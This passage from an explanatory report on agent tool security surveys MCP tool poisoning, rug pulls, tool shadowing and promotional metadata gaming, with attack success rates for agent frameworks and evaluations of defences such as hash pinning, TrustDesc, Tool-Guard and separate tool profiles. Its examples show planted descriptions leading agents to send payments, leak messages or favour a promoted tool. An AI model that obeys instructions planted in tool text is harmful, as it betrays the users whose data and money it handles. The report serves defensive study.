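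The most serious drawback is that a platform may compete with the tools it judges. OpenAI says plugins should offer functions that are "not natively supported" by its own products. This prevents clutter, but it could exclude a better version of something OpenAI already offers, and a plugin might lose its place if OpenAI later built the same feature. OpenAI also decides which plugins get more prominent placement or proactive suggestions. Its Fair play clause forbids plugins from steering the model towards themselves, but the guidelines contain no equivalent rule for OpenAI's own tools.

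Outsiders could check a platform fairly easily if it published its ranking criteria, the number of plugins it rejects under each rule, and how often its model picks the company's own tools over equivalent plugins. Researchers could measure how often the model favors the company's tools themselves by swapping names and descriptions, as they already do with third-party tools. Without such figures, developers have to trust that the platform applies its rules to benefit users rather than its own products.

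## What can the people who build and run agents do?

Registries mostly check tools before anybody installs them, but an agent's own software handles a tool's metadata every time it loads the tool, so that software is the last place to stop a bad description before the model reads it. None of the agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested in July 2026 deliberately blocked bad descriptions. Developers can add several defences, and some cut attack rates sharply, but each does nothing against at least one kind of abuse.

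### Who checks descriptions now?

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the eleven frameworks they tested (the twelfth configuration was OpenAI's plain interface). In each one, they found where the code passes a server's description unchanged into the model's context. No framework checked descriptions for planted instructions, web addresses or encoded text, and none compared a description with the version it had received before.

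Some features can be mistaken for defences against tool poisoning. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but the user approves the action without learning which text prompted it. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage but doesn't keep poisoned text from reaching the model. Pydantic AI checks that a parameter schema has the right structure, but accepts any string as a description.

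Nine of the twelve configurations had nearly the same attack success rate. The other three differed for reasons that had nothing to do with checking the text:

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to load two tools with the same name |
| Nine others | 23.4–26.1% | – |
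| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code |

In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused an honest tool's name. Pydantic AI refused to register the duplicate, so 250 tests ended before the model received anything. Without those tests, its rate would be 25.0%, close to the other frameworks' rates. Refusing duplicates takes little effort and is worth copying, but an attacker can get around it by choosing a new name. The comparison is slightly unfair to five other frameworks, including LangChain. Their adapters would have failed or dropped one of the duplicates, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version.

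AG2's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because the models still wrote the malicious calls, and a different execution method would have run them.

Across the nine configurations with similar averages, the typical model's rate still varied by about 10 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. A team should therefore test the exact combination it plans to use, and test again after a model update, since no model provider guarantees resistance to injection. Shaikh and Montaruli have released their testing software, mcpvenom, as open source.

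They also built a simple scanner to see how much a framework could catch without a language model. It flagged descriptions that contained instruction patterns, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine only included guidance on when to use a related tool instead, which is good documentation.

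The pattern check made all 20 catches. The scanner missed attacks that came through tool results, manipulated the values in a call, or used Chinese or German. The value-manipulation and non-English attacks had been among the most successful in the main experiment, so the catch rate may overstate how much harm the scanner would prevent.

### Who should be responsible?

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five separate disclosures. All five were rejected, for different reasons:

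- **The MCP developer kit's maintainers** replied that the protection against rug pulls is the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls".
- **LangChain** rejected two reports. It said its library should pass on exactly what a server provides and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It described the behaviour in the second report, about skipped checks on tool inputs, as intended.
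- **Microsoft** answered that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. (AG2, which the researchers tested, is a separate project that grew out of AutoGen.)
- **deepset**, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service. It agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

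Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. A library that carries messages is poorly suited to judge which sentences are acceptable, as the scanner's false alarms show. But if the developer kit relies on the host, the framework relies on the model and everyone relies on the user, a poisoned description can pass through every layer unchecked. Even so, a framework can refuse duplicate names and detect changed descriptions without deciding what the text means.

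Anthropic made a similar argument in a dispute over a different risk. OX Security found that a feature for adding local MCP servers would run any system command entered into it, even if no server started. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later advised caution with such connections and said developers were responsible for securing their own code. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, couldn't each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

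Anthropic's reply is persuasive when the person giving permission can read the command and owns the machine that will run it, because a local server is a program that something has to start. It is less persuasive for online services that accept such settings from strangers, and OX reported running commands on six live services of real companies. The argument is weaker still for poisoned descriptions, because many hosts never show users the text they are supposedly approving.

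### Fixing a fingerprint of approved metadata

A host can detect a changed tool description by comparing hashes, a method often called pinning. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash, a short code derived from the tool's metadata, and stores it. Each time the server sends its tool list, the host computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, the host blocks the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

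Suppose the weather tool from the Lyon example later gains an input called `recent_messages`. The hash no longer matches, and the host can show the user the new line. The hash check works even if the server never announces the change, which answers the developer kit maintainers' point about notifications.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose hashing a tool's description and schema. A host should probably also hash the annotations, because a provider could otherwise relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the hash.

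The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) identifies the same gap, warning that a server which users already trust can often change its abilities or its access to data without new approval. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation, then switched after its second use to one that got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Checking the new instruction against a stored fingerprint of the original would have revealed the switch.

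Pinning preserves a description that was poisoned from the start, and it doesn't cover tool results or changes to a server's code. A hash will catch any change in the text it covers, but somebody still has to read the change. Kraishan found that servers often change what they advertise, so users could get many alerts about harmless changes and start approving them all. None of these studies measured how well pinning works with real users.

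For local servers, developers can also pin the package to a specific version. Anyone who had kept postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the line of code that copied their emails. But developers who pin a version also miss security fixes until they update.

### Writing the description from the code

TrustDesc, an April 2026 system from Ye and colleagues, discards the provider's description of a tool and writes a new one from the tool's code in three stages.

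First, it finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and traces the other functions that this one can reach. A language model then removes code that the tool never uses, such as the year filter in the paper-search tool described earlier.

TrustDesc deletes the programmer's comments, because a provider could put promotional text there too. It also cuts function and variable names to 20 characters and removes boastful words from them. A language model then writes a description from the remaining code.

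In the last stage, an agent tests the claims in the new description. For one spreadsheet tool, the model had written that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The agent tried a formula without the sign and got an error, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. Writing a description took 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, or 52 seconds and 10.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once written, the new descriptions barely changed the cost of running tasks.

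The researchers also made worse copies of 12 tools and had the agent choose between each copy and its original, using descriptions from TrustDesc for both. The agent picked the copy 41.6% of the time when it lacked security checks, 18.8% when it lacked one feature and 14.5% when it lacked two. So the new descriptions helped the agent choose the better tool, although missing security checks made only a small difference to its choice.

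A provider could still try to influence the description through the names in its code. When an automated attacker spent 15 rounds choosing flattering names, the altered tool's selection rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4%, where an even split would be 50%. Ye and colleagues stress that the rate didn't rise over time. But a real provider would keep its best version, so the 67.4% matters more than the trend, even if that result was partly luck.

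The evidence on poisoning is weaker. The researchers took seven published examples of manipulated descriptions, five of which contained planted instructions. They checked that the offending words were missing from the new versions but didn't run the attacks.

TrustDesc also needs the source code, which rules out most remote servers. The researchers dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account. The system also relies on the code being benign, on the grounds that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools. But malicious code caused most of the confirmed damage in the ClawHub and npm campaigns. Because the last stage runs the tool, anyone using this method on an unfamiliar server should isolate the server first.

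### Keeping one tool's text away from another

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, present Tool-Guard, a defence from June 2026 against descriptions that misuse other tools. Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the balance tool's description demands a "security" transfer to the attacker first. Tool-Guard would handle it like this:

1. All the tools start in one list. The model reads their descriptions and proposes a call to the payment tool.
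2. Before anything runs, a language model checks whether the payment tool fits the user's request. It also checks whether the details of the call, such as the account number, come from the user or from earlier results.
3. The account number comes from neither, so Tool-Guard blocks the call and moves the payment tool to a second list.
4. The model now plans from each list separately, so the balance tool's description can't affect how it uses the payment tool.

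Tool-Guard moves the tool the attacker wanted to misuse, not the poisoned tool, which it may be unable to identify. The payment tool stays available in case the user does want to pay someone.

Shi and colleagues (not the team behind ToolHijacker) compared this with five other defences. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and poisoned about 40% of the tools. The attack and task results are for GPT-4o, and the token counts are for GPT-4o-mini without an attack.

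| Defence | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore injected instructions | 42.3% → 19.6% | 80.4% → 76.3% | About the same |
| Removing tools unrelated to the task | 42.3% → 10.3% | 78.4% → 69.1% | 0.6 times |
| Repeating the user's request after each call | 39.2% → 43.3% | 76.3% → 85.6% | 3.5 times |
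| DRIFT (generated security rules) | 20.6% → 24.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% | 4.1 times |
| Progent (generated limits on privileges) | 32.0% → 19.6% | 73.2% → 43.3% | 3.7 times |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 1.5 times |

Each task accounts for about one percentage point, so small differences mean little. The starting rates also vary, partly because the researchers wrote special attacks to mislead the rule generators in DRIFT and Progent. Tool-Guard still has a large advantage. It also cut the attack rate from 52.6% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32.0% to 1.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

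Tool-Guard combines checks with separate lists. With the checks alone, attacks succeeded just as rarely, but the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks. The separate lists keep the agent useful after a check has failed.

The main drawback is that tasks took about 3.7 times as long as with no defence. Shi and colleagues also tripled the number of tools to see how the defence would scale. Without an attack, the Slack tasks took 22% longer than with the original number of tools, and the office tasks took 42% longer. They reported only the delay for this test, so it's still unknown whether the defence stops as many attacks when there are more tools.

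Two details of the published prompts weaken the claim of isolation. The planning prompt contains both lists, with an instruction not to mix them. If the experiments used it as printed, the separation depended on the model following that instruction. The prompt for checking whether a tool fits the request also includes that tool's own description, so a poisoned tool could influence the check. This may not matter much in practice, because attacks succeeded only a low single-digit percentage of the time even when the researchers also poisoned the most used tools.

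Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests. The benefit would be smaller with a model that already resists nearly all known attacks, but the delay might be just as long.

### Making promotion less profitable

Gaming needs different defences, because a boast contains no harmful action to block. Sneh and colleagues tried having the agent's model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing. They tested this against ToolTweak, their automated search for winning descriptions, and then let the attacker tune its text against the defence:

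| Selection rate of the promoted tool | No defence | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% |

Paraphrasing helped on every model, but an attacker who adapted to it recovered much of the lost selection rate, and all of it on Qwen and Llama. Paraphrasing worked better against the fixed promotional suffix, reducing its selection rate to between 20% and 38%, where an even share would be 20%. Tool names were not rewritten, so a name like "BestWeather" would survive. A false factual claim could also survive, because rewriting a description in neutral language doesn't check whether it is true.

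Sneh and colleagues also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Such filters look for the strange strings that some automated attacks produce, but ToolTweak's descriptions are fluent. They were on average less surprising than the honest ones, and the two groups overlapped almost completely, so no simple cut-off could separate them. The promotional descriptions tended to be longer, and combining length with perplexity separated the groups better, but the researchers didn't build a filter that used both.

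Blankenstein and colleagues use a small model (Qwen3-14B) to pick out every tool that can do the job, without judging the tools' wording. The software then chooses one of these at random and gives the main model only that tool. On the scale where 0 means an even split, GPT-4.1 mini's bias towards particular tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108, and its bias towards positions in the list fell from 0.422 to 0.079.

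Of the tools the small model picked, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable tools. An honest provider whose tool it regularly missed would get no calls. Blankenstein and colleagues infer from the accurate picks that agents would complete as many tasks as before, but they give no before-and-after figures.

Random choice makes sense only if the suitable tools are equally good. If one weather service is more accurate than the others, sampling evenly sends most requests to worse ones. Random choice also rewards duplication. Suppose four providers list one tool each and a fifth lists five copies of its own. The fifth gets about 56% of the calls, even if its descriptions are accurate. Choosing randomly among providers instead of tools would fix this, as long as each provider has only one account.

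### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. This limits the damage from an attack even when nobody detects the bad text.

The NSA gives the example of a GitHub MCP server that has blanket access to act for a user in both public and private code repositories. A malicious tool could then have the agent read private material and publish it in a public repository. Limiting the server's credentials to one repository would prevent this.

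Whole tools can be left out too. Consider an agent that can use email, files and the web, plus two remote third-party servers, one for searching flights and one for translating documents. Counting routes as before, outsiders can get text in through four of these (all but the files). Two hold private data (email and files), and four can send data out (again, all but the files). That makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 routes for stealing data. Now suppose the user splits the agent into four profiles, each with its own tools, conversation and memory:

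| Profile | Tools | Ways in | Private sources | Ways out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Documents | Files | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | Web, flight search | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Translation | Files, translator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thirty of the 32 routes disappear. A web page can no longer get the agent to email a private file to a stranger, because no profile has all the tools for it. The flight server can't use tool shadowing to redirect emails either, because its description is never in the same context as the email tool.

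Two routes remain. In the mail profile, an incoming message could contain instructions to forward other messages to an attacker. The user could close this route by letting the agent write drafts but not send them. In the translation profile, the translator's description could contain instructions to pass it extra files. If the user gave that profile access to only one folder, containing just the documents to translate, the route would stay open, but an attacker could steal little through it.

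The split fails if untrusted text moves between profiles. For instance, if the travel profile saved a web page among the user's files, the documents profile would later read any instructions in it. The documents profile could not send data out, but it might still delete or change files.

Profiles also restrict only the agent. A local third-party server runs with the user's own access, so malicious code in it could read the files directly. To prevent this, the user would have to run the server in a sandbox, which restricts what the program can reach. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because that server had to be able to send email to work.

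Separate profiles are less convenient. To find a flight and email it to a friend, the user now has to work in two profiles and copy the result from one to the other. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all data flow between servers, the agent completed far fewer tasks. A less strict rule could let only simple values, such as a flight number and a date, pass between profiles, since these leave little room for hidden instructions.

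Software can also limit which tools are available for each task, as the tool filter and Progent did in tests by Shi and colleagues, but poisoned tool descriptions may mislead the software. A person can avoid that problem by setting up each task's tool profile in advance, as long as third-party text doesn't influence which tools they choose.

The NSA also advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, because many popular servers have been abandoned. It recommends reviewing the code under the strictest available process, running servers locally when possible, and offering approved ones internally through a registry. Local servers are easier to inspect and keep at a fixed version, but they need sandboxing more than remote ones do.

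### Which defence helps against what?

The ratings below are based on the test results and on reasoning about each design. "Limits damage" means that the attack may still work but can reach less.

| Defence | Metadata gaming | Tool poisoning | Rug pulls | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing duplicate names | No | Only if the attacker copies a name | Only if the new version copies a name | No |
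| Pattern scanner | No | Partly; caught 20 of 45 scenarios | Partly, if it scans every update | No |
| Pinned metadata | No | Only text added after approval | Yes, for changes to metadata | No |
| Descriptions written from code | Partly | Probably; no live attacks tested | Only if rewritten after each update | No |
| Tool-Guard | No | Yes, in tests on older models | Probably, for text that misuses other tools | No |
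| Neutral paraphrasing | Partly; weaker once the attacker adapts | Untested | Untested | No |
| Even sampling among suitable tools | Yes, unless a provider lists copies | Untested | No | No |
| Least privilege and separate profiles | No | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits what the agent hands over |
| Sandbox for local servers | No | No | Limits damage from changed code | Limits damage |
| Fixed package versions | No | No | Yes, for local code until the next update | Only code added later |
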